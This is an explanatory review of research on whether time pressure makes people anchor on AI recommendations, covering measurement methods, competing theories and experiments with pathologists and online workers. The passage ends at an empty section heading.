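# Time pressure and anchoring on AI recommendations

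## What anchoring on an AI recommendation is and how it is measured

People who make decisions with the help of an AI system often end up close to its recommendation, even when that recommendation is wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that a person's final judgement moves towards a value or answer they saw earlier. Adjustment is movement away from the anchor as the person takes in their own evidence. Because adjustment needs time, researchers have run experiments that limit time and measure how many of the AI's errors people still catch.

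Suppose a pathologist has ten seconds to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. The screen already shows the AI's estimate of 40%, but the true share is 20%. She thinks 40% looks high and lowers it to 30%. Her estimate is above the 25% minimum for direct DNA sequencing, but the true share is below it, so sequencing the sample could give a false negative. This case is invented, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to 28 pathology professionals in *Stuck on Suggestions*, with a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

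### Anchoring, automation bias and justified trust

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up. The subjects then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. The median estimate was 25 among those who had seen a 10 and 45 among those who had seen a 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap.

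An anchor can also come from the person's own unfinished work. In the same article, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, and they did not extrapolate nearly far enough. No group had longer than five seconds, though, so the result does not show that more time would have helped. (Why people stop adjusting too early is a matter of competing theories, which the next section takes up.)

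If a wheel influences people's estimates about the United Nations, that is an error, because they have no reason to use its number. An AI recommendation usually carries information, so following it can be reasonable. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, raises this objection to experiments in which researchers tell participants that the AI is 85% accurate and then count it as bias when participants follow it.

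A simple calculation shows that the objection is strong. Suppose a question has a yes or no answer, the AI is right 85% of the time, a person alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 36% of cases, and the AI will be right in about 71% of those. A person who cannot tell which disagreements the AI is right about will be correct most often by always accepting its answer. This is rational, even though it means accepting all of the AI's errors.

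Overreliance usually means following the AI when it is wrong, which does not in itself prove a bias. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard. It calculates how often an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI when the AI and the human disagree, and counts only reliance above that level as overreliance. This is the right way to separate anchoring from justified trust, but it is hard to apply because the experimenter has to know how well the information on the screen predicted the correct answer.

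Automation bias is a related idea from aviation research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They make omission errors when they miss a problem that the machine failed to flag, and commission errors when they follow a wrong instruction from it. Automation bias differs from anchoring in whether the person checks the evidence. The pathologist who went from 40% to 30% was anchored, because she looked at the tissue but adjusted too little. A colleague who typed in 40% without looking would show automation bias.

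Anchoring and automation bias are hard to tell apart in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These drops are large, but we can't tell from them whether the readers had stopped examining the images or had examined them and adjusted too little from the suggestion. Collins raises the same difficulty for yes/no tasks, where researchers can observe only whether the person disagreed. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as one facet of automation bias and use a single measure as a proxy for both.

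### What "time pressure" refers to

Researchers use the phrase for at least four arrangements, and each of them takes something different away from the person.

- **A short viewing time.** The image disappears after a few seconds, but the person can take as long as they like to answer. They lose evidence and keep the time to think about it.
- **A hard answer deadline.** The interface stops accepting input at a fixed moment, so looking, thinking and responding all compete for the same seconds.
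- **A visible timer without a deadline.** The clock runs but nothing happens when it reaches zero. Any effect has to come from the feeling of urgency.
- **A batch quota.** The person has a total amount of time for a whole job or pile of cases and can spend a minute on one and five seconds on the next.

Real experiments mix these. The countdown in the pathology study was both a visible timer and a deadline, because it changed appearance as it ran and restricted what participants could do once it expired. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave people exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. Participants could not move on early, so they gained nothing by rushing.

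*Offloading Score* (2026) used much longer time limits, giving participants either one hour or four hours in total to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. There were 20 participants under each limit. The study aimed to validate a new measure of reliance by testing whether it was higher under the shorter limit. Because this design assumes that time pressure increases reliance, a positive result would be weak evidence that it does.

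### Who answers first

An AI-first display shows the recommendation before the person answers. In an answer-first display the person answers alone, then sees the recommendation and may revise. Computer scientists usually call these the concurrent and sequential designs.

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used an answer-first display, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and 4 used the AI-first order (some used both). Recording a first answer lets researchers see what the advice changed. But Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that many real decisions don't include this step, and that people may anchor on their own initial guess instead of on the AI.

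The order can change behaviour, too. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje et al., 2026) found that delaying the AI's input and showing it only selectively reduced overreliance in a face-matching task, but people also disregarded correct advice more often. Anyone who applies a result from one display to the other should say so.

Time limits further complicate answer-first experiments because they can apply to the first answer, the revision, or both. If the first answer is timed, it will tend to be worse, and a person who knows this has a good reason to rely on the AI when revising it.

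In the pathology study, participants judged all the images alone, waited two weeks, and then judged the same images with the AI's estimate on the screen. This gives an unaided answer without making people commit to it moments before they see the advice. However, some of the change between rounds may have nothing to do with the AI, because people do not give identical estimates on two occasions.

### Counting accepted errors

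The most direct measure is how often people agree with wrong recommendations. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 cases out of 100 and the person accepts 12 of those errors. The overreliance rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%. The correction rate is the share of wrong recommendations for which the person's final answer is right. On a yes/no question it is the remaining 40%, since rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. With more than two options it can be lower. If the person rejects eight errors but finds the right answer in only five of those cases, the correction rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%.

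Rastogi and colleagues measure anchoring as the probability that a person agrees with the AI when that person has some reason to choose differently. To create such situations, they took eight cases of medium difficulty on which the AI had been right, reversed the prediction that participants saw, and mixed these "probe" cases with 28 ordinary ones.

However, agreement with wrong advice means little unless agreement with correct advice is also measured. On a yes/no task, a person who rejects every recommendation corrects all of the AI's errors but also overturns all of its correct answers. The overall rate of agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, an AI is right on seven decisions out of ten and a person follows it on seven. The person's final accuracy is 100% if those are the seven the AI got right, but only 40% if they include all three of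 its errors.

Some real figures make it possible to go further. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements. When the AI contradicted a person's first answer and was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it contradicted them and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, and so gave way in the other 20%. Signal detection theory, a standard method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from their general readiness to say yes, turns these into two numbers. With H for the rate of accepting right advice and F for the rate of accepting wrong advice:

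d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, d′ measures the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and c the general reluctance to accept advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of about 0.43, which is low, and a c of about 0.63, which means people were generally reluctant.

A deadline might raise acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 30%. If acceptance of right advice also rises, from 34% to 46%, d′ hardly changes, and people have only become more willing to accept advice of either kind. In these datasets the AI contradicted people correctly on 21% of cases and wrongly on 13%, so final accuracy would rise by about one percentage point. If acceptance of right advice instead stays at 34%, d′ falls to about 0.11 and accuracy drops by a little over a point. An experiment that reported only the acceptance of wrong advice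 would find the same ten-point rise in both situations, so it could not show whether the deadline had reduced accuracy.

### What people would have answered alone

Suppose a person agrees with 12 of the AI's 20 errors. If she would have made nine of the same mistakes without help, the AI can have misled her on three cases at most. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make this their main argument for collecting a first, unaided answer, since agreement alone cannot show whether the AI influenced a person or she would have given the same answer anyway. They exclude every case in which the first answer already matches the advice, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows the same rule. On a yes/no question, this leaves four possible outcomes.

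| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correction |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |

A negative consultation, a right first answer that the person gives up for wrong advice, is the cleanest evidence of damage by the AI. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 of them in 560 assessments, or about 7%, along with 29 positive consultations. (An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold.)

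The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right and no negative consultation could occur. In the data of Berger and colleagues, people gave up a right answer in 20% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it. Such cases made up only 13% of the total, so the same behaviour occurred in 2.6% of all cases. Because the 7% and the 20% have different denominators, the lower figure does not show that the pathologists were more resistant to wrong advice.

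The unaided answers also need to come from people working under the same time limit as those using the AI. Without the AI, the pathologists missed the true percentage by an average of 13.6 points with no countdown and 15.3 points with one. If researchers compared AI-assisted answers given under a countdown with unaided answers given without one, they would wrongly attribute some of this increase in error to the AI.

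### Measuring how far people move

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure the size of the pull. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a person first estimates 30, receives advice of 60 and then answers 45, they have moved 15 of the 30 points towards the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The weight is negative if they move away from the advice and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. Some experiments use a normalised variant, which also has flaws.

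No single weight marks the point at which taking advice becomes a bias, because a weight of 0.5 is sensible if the AI is as good as the person but far too high if the AI is guessing. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when advice is well-intentioned and independent of one's own estimate. They also cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average. General practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave its advice a weight of about 0.54.

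The weight of advice also does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the pathologist in the opening example would have said 20% on her own. Her final 30%, against the AI's 40%, gives a weight of 0.5, and because it crosses the 25% threshold, it is also a negative consultation. A colleague who moves from 20% to 24% after the same advice has a weight of 0.2 and no negative consultation. Another who moves from 24% to 26% has a weight of only about 0.13 but crosses the threshold, overturning a correct answer. Time pressure could therefore increase the average weight of advice without increasing the number of correct answers overturned.

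## Why less time may leave people closer to the AI's answer

People may rely more on an AI under a deadline for three reasons. They may start from its answer and run out of time to adjust away from it. Its answer may draw their attention to the evidence that supports it. Or they may realise that haste has made their own judgement worse and sensibly give the AI's answer more weight. Each of these can produce the same rise in accepted errors, but relying more on the AI is only sometimes a mistake, and more time would only sometimes help.

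### Adjustment cut short

Tversky and Kahneman explained their wheel-of-fortune result by proposing that people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2006) suggested that people stop at the first value that seems plausible unless they are able and willing to search for a better one. A range of values usually seems plausible, so people stop near the edge closest to the anchor. If the pathologist from the earlier example considers anything between 10% and 30% plausible, she will come down from the AI's 40% and stop at 30%, although the true value is 20%, the middle of her range. A deadline could stop her before she reaches 30%, or keep her from searching below it.

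Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. They call it resource-rational, meaning that people make the best use of limited time and mental effort. In the model, a person repeatedly considers a small random change to their current estimate. They always make the change if the new value seems more probable than the old one. If it seems less probable, they make it only some of the time. After enough steps the estimate no longer depends on where it started, but each step costs time. On average, the pull of the anchor shrinks by a constant proportion per step:

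average estimate ≈ a·rᵗ + x·(1 − rᵗ)

Here a is the anchor, x is the value the person's own evidence points to, t is the number of steps, and r is the share of the gap that remains after each step.

Suppose the AI says 60, the person's evidence points to 30, and each step closes 20% of the gap, so r is 0.8. The person is at 54 after one step, 45.4 after three, and 33.2 after ten. If 30 is the answer they would have given alone, rᵗ is also the weight of advice, which falls from 0.51 after three steps to 0.11 after ten.

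In the model, people choose the number of steps that minimises expected error plus a penalty for the time taken. Here the first step removes 6 points of error, the second 4.8 and the fifth about 2.5. If the penalty for each step equals 2 points of error, five steps are worth taking and the person ends at 39.8. If the penalty doubles, only two steps are worth taking and the person ends at 49.2. Even after five steps, the person is well above what the evidence supports, but stopping there is still the best use of their time.

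A deadline limits the number of steps without penalizing each one, so it changes nothing for people who would have stopped earlier anyway. Someone who wants to take five steps does equally well with time for six or ten. An experiment that compares two generous limits could therefore find no effect even if the model is correct.

The model also implies that the order of answers matters. In an AI-first display, the AI's 60 is the natural starting point, whereas in an answer-first display, the person has already settled on 30 and may adjust from there towards the AI's answer. A deadline on the revision would cut that adjustment short and leave them closer to their own answer, reducing reliance on the AI.

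Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested the model in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. Participants saw a bus timetable and the time a traveller reached the stop, then predicted when the traveller would depart. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, but they had no deadline. The researchers supplied an anchor by first asking whether the departure would be before or after a certain time. On average, participants adjusted by 37.2% of the distance from the anchor to the correct answer without the time penalty, and by 28.2% with it. In a separate experiment without supplied anchors, the drop was larger, from 50.7% to 31.0%.

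The researchers inferred these percentages indirectly, from how strongly people's predictions varied with the true departure times. A hurried participant who barely read the timetable and clicked somewhere in the middle would also have scored as adjusting less, even if the anchor had no influence. The supplied anchors were a full bus interval apart (20 minutes in one scenario), but the starting points inferred from people's answers were only three minutes apart. So the experiment shows that people use less of the evidence under time pressure, but it gives weaker support to the idea that they stay near the number they were shown.

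Actual time limits did not increase anchoring in any of the four preregistered studies, with 898 participants in total, that Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) report in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a high or a low hint. Half of them had two minutes for all 30 rivers, less than the fastest person in a pilot had needed. High hints produced estimates 1,629 km longer than low hints in the hurried group and 1,507 km longer in the other group, a difference well within what chance could produce. In another study, 368 people answered classic anchoring questions, some of them with a limit of seven seconds per question. Anchoring was strong, but the limit did not increase it, even though it cut the average answering time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds.

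The remaining two studies are less informative because neither produced the usual pull towards the anchor, which left little effect for a time limit to strengthen. One gave people between 4 and 22 seconds to mark the distance between two cities on a scale, and the other gave them one second to choose between two counts of letters.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that any anchor has a stronger effect when time is short. However, Röseler and colleagues point out that hurried people may take their steps faster instead of taking fewer. Trivia also differs from most work with an AI, because someone who estimates the length of the Volga has nothing to read and may recall whatever they know within a few seconds. A pathologist or a loan officer has a case to read and may leave some of it unexamined under a deadline. I expect time to matter more in that kind of work, but this is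 a guess based on the tasks, not a finding.

The older evidence that effort matters has also weakened. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a replication database, lists two attempts to repeat parts of Epley and Gilovich's 2006 work. One found evidence against the claim that warning people about anchoring changes how far they adjust from anchors they came up with themselves. The other found that anchoring was robust, but neither such warnings nor an extra mental task changed its strength.

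### Selective search

Anchors may also work by changing which evidence people consider. In the selective accessibility model, which Strack and Mussweiler proposed in 1997, a person who sees an anchor first tests whether it could be the true value. This brings to mind facts that fit the anchor, and the person bases the estimate on those facts. Someone who has just considered whether the Mississippi is 1,200 miles long will remember facts that suit a river of about that length, so their estimate can end up near 1,200 even if they never adjust from that number.

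The same could happen with evidence on a screen. An AI estimate of 40% tumour cells might lead the pathologist to look first at the densest cluster in the image. She could examine that cluster carefully for a full minute and still answer 40%, because it supports the estimate. More time would help only if she eventually moved on to the rest of the image; otherwise it might make her more confident in the wrong answer. If she did move on, the AI would have affected only the order of her search, and a short viewing time would do harm by ending the search before she reached the contrary evidence.

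A distinction between two kinds of anchor gives a specific reason to take this explanation seriously for AI advice. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, Epley and Gilovich (2001) distinguished anchors that people generate themselves from anchors that an experimenter supplies. For example, an American who does not know when George Washington became president may think of 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and count upwards. That anchor is self-generated, and the person knows from the start that it is too low. When participants described their thinking, they mentioned adjustment only from self-generated anchors. In two further studies, some participants nodded while they answered and others shook their heads, on the theory that nodding makes people readier to accept a value. Those who nodded gave answers closer to the anchor, but again only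 when it was self-generated.

An AI's recommendation is a supplied anchor. If people do not adjust from supplied anchors, a deadline cannot cut adjustment short, so the first explanation fails for AI recommendations.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, replied that people adjust from both kinds of anchor. The main evidence against adjustment from supplied anchors was that paying people for accuracy did not move their answers further from the anchor. But this makes sense if people do not know which way to adjust. Suppose someone is given an anchor of 500,000 and guesses that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If they are then offered money for accuracy, they have no reason to go higher, since they may already have gone too far or in the wrong direction. When Simmons and colleagues asked students for the distance from Detroit to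 Phoenix, 51% of those who knew it was less than the anchor thought they had adjusted too little, compared with 27% of those who had to work out the direction themselves.

In the main test, 249 students answered ten questions with supplied anchors, and some of them could win $100 for the most accurate answers. The prize moved estimates further from the anchor on all ten questions, but only when students knew whether the true answer was above or below it. In another study, people could revise their earlier answers for a prize. They moved away from absurd anchors, such as an average December temperature of 85°F in Montreal. With plausible anchors, such as 39°F, they either did not move or moved slightly back towards the anchor.

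I find this reply convincing about supplied anchors in general, although it concerns money, not time. If extra time works like extra motivation, it should help people most with glaring AI errors. A pathologist who sees an estimate of 90% on a slide with few tumour cells knows that the true figure is lower, and each extra second can help her adjust further. If the AI's estimate is 40% and she is unsure whether the true figure is higher or lower, she may well use the extra seconds to persuade herself to return to 40%. Competent AI systems presumably make more subtle errors than glaring ones, which would limit how much extra time can help.

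Simmons and colleagues also note that the two theories are compatible, since a person can recall slanted evidence and still adjust too little. *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring*, a later conference paper, takes the same position in its title and calls selective accessibility the dominant model of its type. Röseler and colleagues, however, consider the selective accessibility model falsified and cite two recent papers that contradict it. The dispute is mostly about what people retrieve from memory. Even if the model is wrong about memory, an AI's answer could still influence where people look in an image or file.

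### Reasonable deference

The third explanation needs no anchoring at all. Less time makes people's own judgement worse, so the AI's answer deserves more weight than before.

Suppose an AI is right on 80% of yes/no questions and a person with ample time is right on 85%, with independent errors. When they disagree, the AI is right only 41% of the time, so the person should keep their own answer. Now a deadline reduces the person's unaided accuracy to 65%. The AI is then right in 68% of the disagreements, and the person should follow it. (The exact percentages depend on independence, but the direction does not. Whenever two parties disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, and in most disagreements it is the one with the higher overall accuracy.)

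This change of policy is sensible, but it scores badly on the usual statistics. With ample time, the person accepts only the 15% of AI errors that they would have made themselves. Under the deadline they accept all of them, so overreliance rises from 15% to 100% and the correction rate falls from 85% to zero. Yet under the deadline they are right 80% of the time by following the AI and would be right only 65% of the time by trusting themselves. An intervention that made them resist the AI without relaxing the deadline would reduce their accuracy.

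The jump is abrupt because the example assumes that the person cannot tell easy cases from hard ones, though real people often can. A hurried person who notices that an applicant's income is missing a digit should override the AI on that case, however poor their average accuracy has become. If people defer reasonably, their acceptance of wrong advice should therefore rise mainly on cases where the deadline has left them unsure, and much less on cases they can still judge at a glance.

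It also predicts that more time should reduce reliance if and only if it improves people's unaided judgement. A reasonable person who learns nothing more about the case in the extra time has no grounds to depart from the AI more often.

### One formula for bias and deference

Rastogi and colleagues proposed a formula that can express all of this. It starts from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities in the light of evidence, and adds an exponent to each of its ingredients:

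P(answer | case, AI) ∝ P(case | answer)^α × P(AI's output | answer)^β × P(answer)^γ

The first term is the person's own evidence from the case, the second is the information in the AI's output, and the third is what the person believed beforehand. The person chooses the answer with the higher result. If all three exponents are 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, assuming the person takes in the case and the AI's output independently.

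Values other than 1 represent biases. Rastogi and colleagues define anchoring as β above 1, meaning that the person gives the AI's output too much weight. Selective search distorts α, because the person uses only part of the evidence. A γ above 1 represents confirmation bias, the tendency to hold on to what one already believed.

Suppose, for example, that both answers seemed equally likely at the start, so the last term cancels out. The AI is right 70% of the time, which gives odds of 7:3 in favour of its answer. The person's own evidence is 3:1 against it. The combined odds are 7/3 × 1/3, or 7:9, so an unbiased person gives the AI's answer a 44% chance of being right and overrides it.

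That decision can change in two ways. With anchoring, β rises to 1.5, the AI's odds grow from 2.33 to about 3.56, the combined odds become roughly 1.19 to 1, and the person accepts the AI's answer. With reasonable deference, every exponent stays at 1, but the person has time to find evidence of only 2:1 against the AI, so the combined odds are 7:6 and the person again accepts. The final probability that the AI is right is 54% in both cases, so even asking the person how confident they are would not reveal which had happened.

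| | Own evidence against the AI | β | Combined odds for the AI's answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, ample time | 3:1 | 1 | 0.78 | Override |
| Anchored | 3:1 | 1.5 | 1.19 | Accept |
| Unbiased, rushed | 2:1 | 1 | 1.17 | Accept |

The same problem arises with other numbers, because multiplying all three exponents by the same factor never changes which answer comes out ahead. With equal starting odds, a person who overweights the AI by half (β = 1.5, α = 1) makes the same choice on every case as a person who gives the AI its proper weight and their own evidence two-thirds of its proper weight (β = 1, α = 0.67). Researchers therefore cannot distinguish these two people from yes/no choices made with the AI's answer on the screen, however many cases the experiment includes.

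This weakens the measure that Rastogi and colleagues use. They show that agreement with the AI rises as β rises, and conclude that agreement measures anchoring. That would follow if the person's own evidence stayed constant, but a time limit is likely to change it. They also found that people disagreed with wrong predictions more often when they had more time. They took this as a sign of weaker anchoring, but people would have done the same if they had only learned more about each case.

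### Whether "bias" is the right word

Collins goes further and argues that the AI's answer in these experiments is a prior rather than an anchor. A prior is a belief that a person reasonably holds before looking at the case. Rastogi and colleagues told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and gave them practice cases on which this was true. Weak evidence should not overturn a strong prior. If one of his children says that a coin is normal and then tosses two heads, Collins still thinks the coin is almost certainly fair.

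In the formula, an accuracy of 85% corresponds to odds of 17:3 that the AI is right. A participant who believed that figure should have overridden the AI only when their own evidence made them more than 85% sure it was wrong. If their evidence was 3:1 against the AI, they should still have accepted its answer, because combining that evidence with the stated accuracy gave the AI a 65% chance of being right. The AI was right on only 58.3% of the test cases, so accepting its answer was often a mistake. But participants could not have known this when the test began, and the mistake came from the information they had received.

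An unbiased person multiplies the same odds whether we call the AI's answer a prior or a piece of evidence. Collins's argument depends on the benchmark, which has to be someone who reasons correctly from what the participants knew, as in Guo and colleagues' framework.

Collins adds that people who work with an AI more often rely on it too little than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He also suspects that if the AI had really been 85% accurate, researchers would have worried about too little reliance. In Berger and colleagues' data, people adopted correct advice that contradicted them only 34% of the time, which fits this view.

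I think Collins is right that a high level of agreement with an AI described as 85% accurate is no evidence of bias. But his argument doesn't fully explain the effect of time. Participants were told the same 85% whether they had 10 seconds or 25, so the prior alone cannot explain why agreement changed. The explanation also requires that people gathered less evidence in 10 seconds, which is plausible but needs its own test. His argument also doesn't rule out that people give the AI more weight than 85% accuracy would justify.

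In the resource-rational model, people's estimates are statistically biased, meaning that on average they miss in the direction of the anchor, but people may still be making the best use of their time. A manager who reads that staff are "biased towards the AI" might wrongly conclude that they need training rather than a longer deadline.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The unaided answers that researchers need under each time limit would also show how much additional deference is reasonable. In Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment, the group without an AI always had 25 seconds per case, according to Collins's summary of the design, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate people would have been alone in 10 seconds. Asking people for their confidence before the AI's answer appears would also help. In the example above, the anchored person would be 75% sure that the AI's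 eventual answer was wrong, and the rushed person only 67% sure.

Researchers could also give people random recommendations and tell them that they are random. A reasonable person would give such advice no weight, with or without a deadline, so if its influence grows under a deadline, the increase must have a cause other than deference. The wheel of fortune experiment was a test of this kind without a deadline.

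Changing the order of the answers is another way to separate the explanations. Suppose people first judge a case without time pressure, then see the AI's answer and have only a few seconds to revise their own. If they defer to the AI reasonably, the deadline should have little effect, because their own evidence is already complete. If they adjust from their own first answer, the deadline should keep them closer to that answer.

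| Observation | Adjustment cut short | Selective search | Reasonable deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know that the advice is random | It pulls, and more so under a deadline | It pulls, but a deadline may make no difference | It does not pull |
| The deadline leaves unaided accuracy unchanged | Reliance can still rise | Reliance may stay the same | Reliance stays the same |
| Only the revision of a first answer has a deadline | People stay closer to their own answer | People may look for support for their own answer | Little changes |
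| Researchers track which parts of the case people examine | The AI's answer need not change what they examine | The AI's answer directs them to evidence that fits it | People may examine less, without favouring the AI's side |

The last row would need eye tracking, or an interface that reveals each piece of information only when the person clicks on it. A record of what people looked at could also help with the difficulty Collins raises about yes/no tasks, because it would show whether people who agreed with the AI had weighed the case or just deferred.

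## Experiments that count how often people accept wrong AI answers

If time pressure keeps people closer to an AI's answer, they should accept more of its errors. Two research teams have tested this with displays that show the AI's answer first. One fixed the number of seconds for each case, and the other put a clock on the screen. Both found that people accepted more errors under time pressure, though the second team found a clear increase only after redesigning its experiment. How to interpret the increase depends heavily on what each team counted as an error.

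### Ten to twenty-five seconds per student

Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict whether students would pass or fail a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student, such as the parents' education and jobs, weekly study hours, absences and past failures. They also saw a prediction from the AI, a logistic regression (a simple statistical formula) that used the same kinds of facts.

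After 15 practice cases with feedback, each worker judged 36 students in four blocks of nine. Each block had a different time limit per case (10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds), and the order of the limits was randomized for each worker. A pilot had suggested that 10 seconds was just enough time and 25 was plenty. Each block included two of the eight probe cases, in which workers saw a wrong prediction because the AI's correct one had been flipped.

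Workers disagreed with the flipped predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% of the time when they had 25. Disagreeing with a flipped prediction meant correcting it, so overreliance on these cases fell from 52% to 33%. On the other 28 cases, workers disagreed about 10% of the time at every time limit.

Rastogi and colleagues fitted a straight line to disagreement against the time limit in seconds. They estimated the uncertainty in its slope with the bootstrap, which refits the line to thousands of random resamples of the data. The slope was 0.01 per second, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.018. Over the 15 seconds between the shortest and longest limits, disagreement therefore rose by about 15 percentage points, with an interval from 1.5 to 27.

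The interval is this wide because there were so few flipped cases. Each worker saw two at each time limit, which gives 94 answers per limit. 48% is therefore about 45 corrections and 67% is about 63, a difference of 18 answers. All the workers also saw the same cases in the same order, so only about a dozen saw any given pair of flipped cases at any given limit. If workers happened to get the easier pairs slightly more often at 25 seconds, that would look like an effect of time.

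Collins also doubts the result because Rastogi and colleagues did not preregister the experiment (publish their planned analysis before collecting data) or release the data. They report a single test of the trend and do not explain why they chose it. Many other tests were possible, and with the lower end of the interval so close to zero, a slightly different one might not have detected a trend.

Collins also suspects a mistake in the chart of results, because 10% disagreement on the ordinary cases seems too low. The second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, which tested a rule for dividing time between cases, gives this suspicion some support. People in that experiment disagreed with 12% to 16% of the AI's answers even when the AI was confident, whereas the ordinary cases in the first experiment included many on which the AI was close to guessing. But the AI in the second experiment lacked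 three of the ten facts, so people had more reason to overrule it.

The false claim that the AI was 85% accurate probably raised overreliance at every time limit. It matters less when comparing the limits, because it was the same at each one. Rastogi and colleagues defend the claim as realistic, since an AI often does worse on new cases than on the ones its developers tested.

The extra time was also compulsory, so someone who decided after eight seconds still had to wait another 17 and could only look at the case again. When asked how often they had used all the available time, 15 workers said frequently, 24 said occasionally and eight said rarely or never. The result therefore shows the effect of making people stay with a case for longer, whereas employees whose deadline is relaxed can finish early.

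### Errors that more time did not reveal

The AI also made seven errors of its own on the 28 cases that were not flipped. Its answers as shown were right on 58.3% of the 36 cases, so 15 were wrong, and eight of those were the flipped cases.

Workers disagreed with the AI on about 10% of the ordinary cases, or 2.8 per person. They could therefore have caught at most 2.8 of the AI's own seven errors, which means they accepted at least 60% of those errors. They did not disagree more often on the ordinary cases when they had more time.

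This is not surprising, because the two kinds of error arose differently. When the AI made its own mistake, the facts on the screen usually suggested the wrong answer, as with a hard-working student who failed for the first time. Reading those facts for another 15 seconds would not help. In a flipped case, the facts favoured one answer but the screen showed the other.

The experiment provides some evidence that time helps people catch errors that contradict the information in front of them. Such errors occur in practice, for example when a person can see something the AI can't, or when the software has a fault. But an AI's errors often don't contradict that information, and the 19-point improvement doesn't show whether time helps people catch those.

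Going from 10 to 25 seconds per case added 135 seconds to a block of nine cases but corrected only about 0.4 of an error (19% of two flipped cases). If the AI made fewer obvious mistakes, people would have even less to find in the extra time.

### Logic puzzles with a clock on the screen

The second team used a task in which people could, in principle, detect every AI error. Swaroop, Buçinca and Doshi-Velez (2023) piloted it in *Adaptive interventions for both accuracy and time in AI-assisted human decision making* with small groups of online participants, who played doctors prescribing medicine to sick aliens. Larger experiments followed in 2024.

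Each alien is a logic puzzle with its own symptoms and rules. One alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating calls for tranquilizers. Tranquilizers therefore account for four of the five symptoms. Vitamins also work, through a different chain of rules, but account for only three. The best medicine earns one point, the second-best earns half a point, and anything else earns nothing.

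The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It also named an intermediate symptom as its reason. Participants could use that symptom to check fairly quickly whether the recommended medicine worked, but they had to go through the other medicines to find out whether it was the best one.

The study created time pressure with visible timers but set no deadline for any single puzzle. One timer counted down the whole work period. Another started at 60 seconds for each puzzle, turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, and then ran into negative numbers, with no other effect. Participants without timers had the same total time and the same instruction to treat as many aliens as they could.

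In the first of the larger experiments, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with the timers alternately on and off. Each person had no AI, an AI-first display, an answer-first display, or a random mixture. With the AI-first display, overreliance was 51% without the timers and 56% with them. If the timers had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time (p = 0.13), so the result is not enough to conclude that they had one.

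### Hurried habits that outlast the clock

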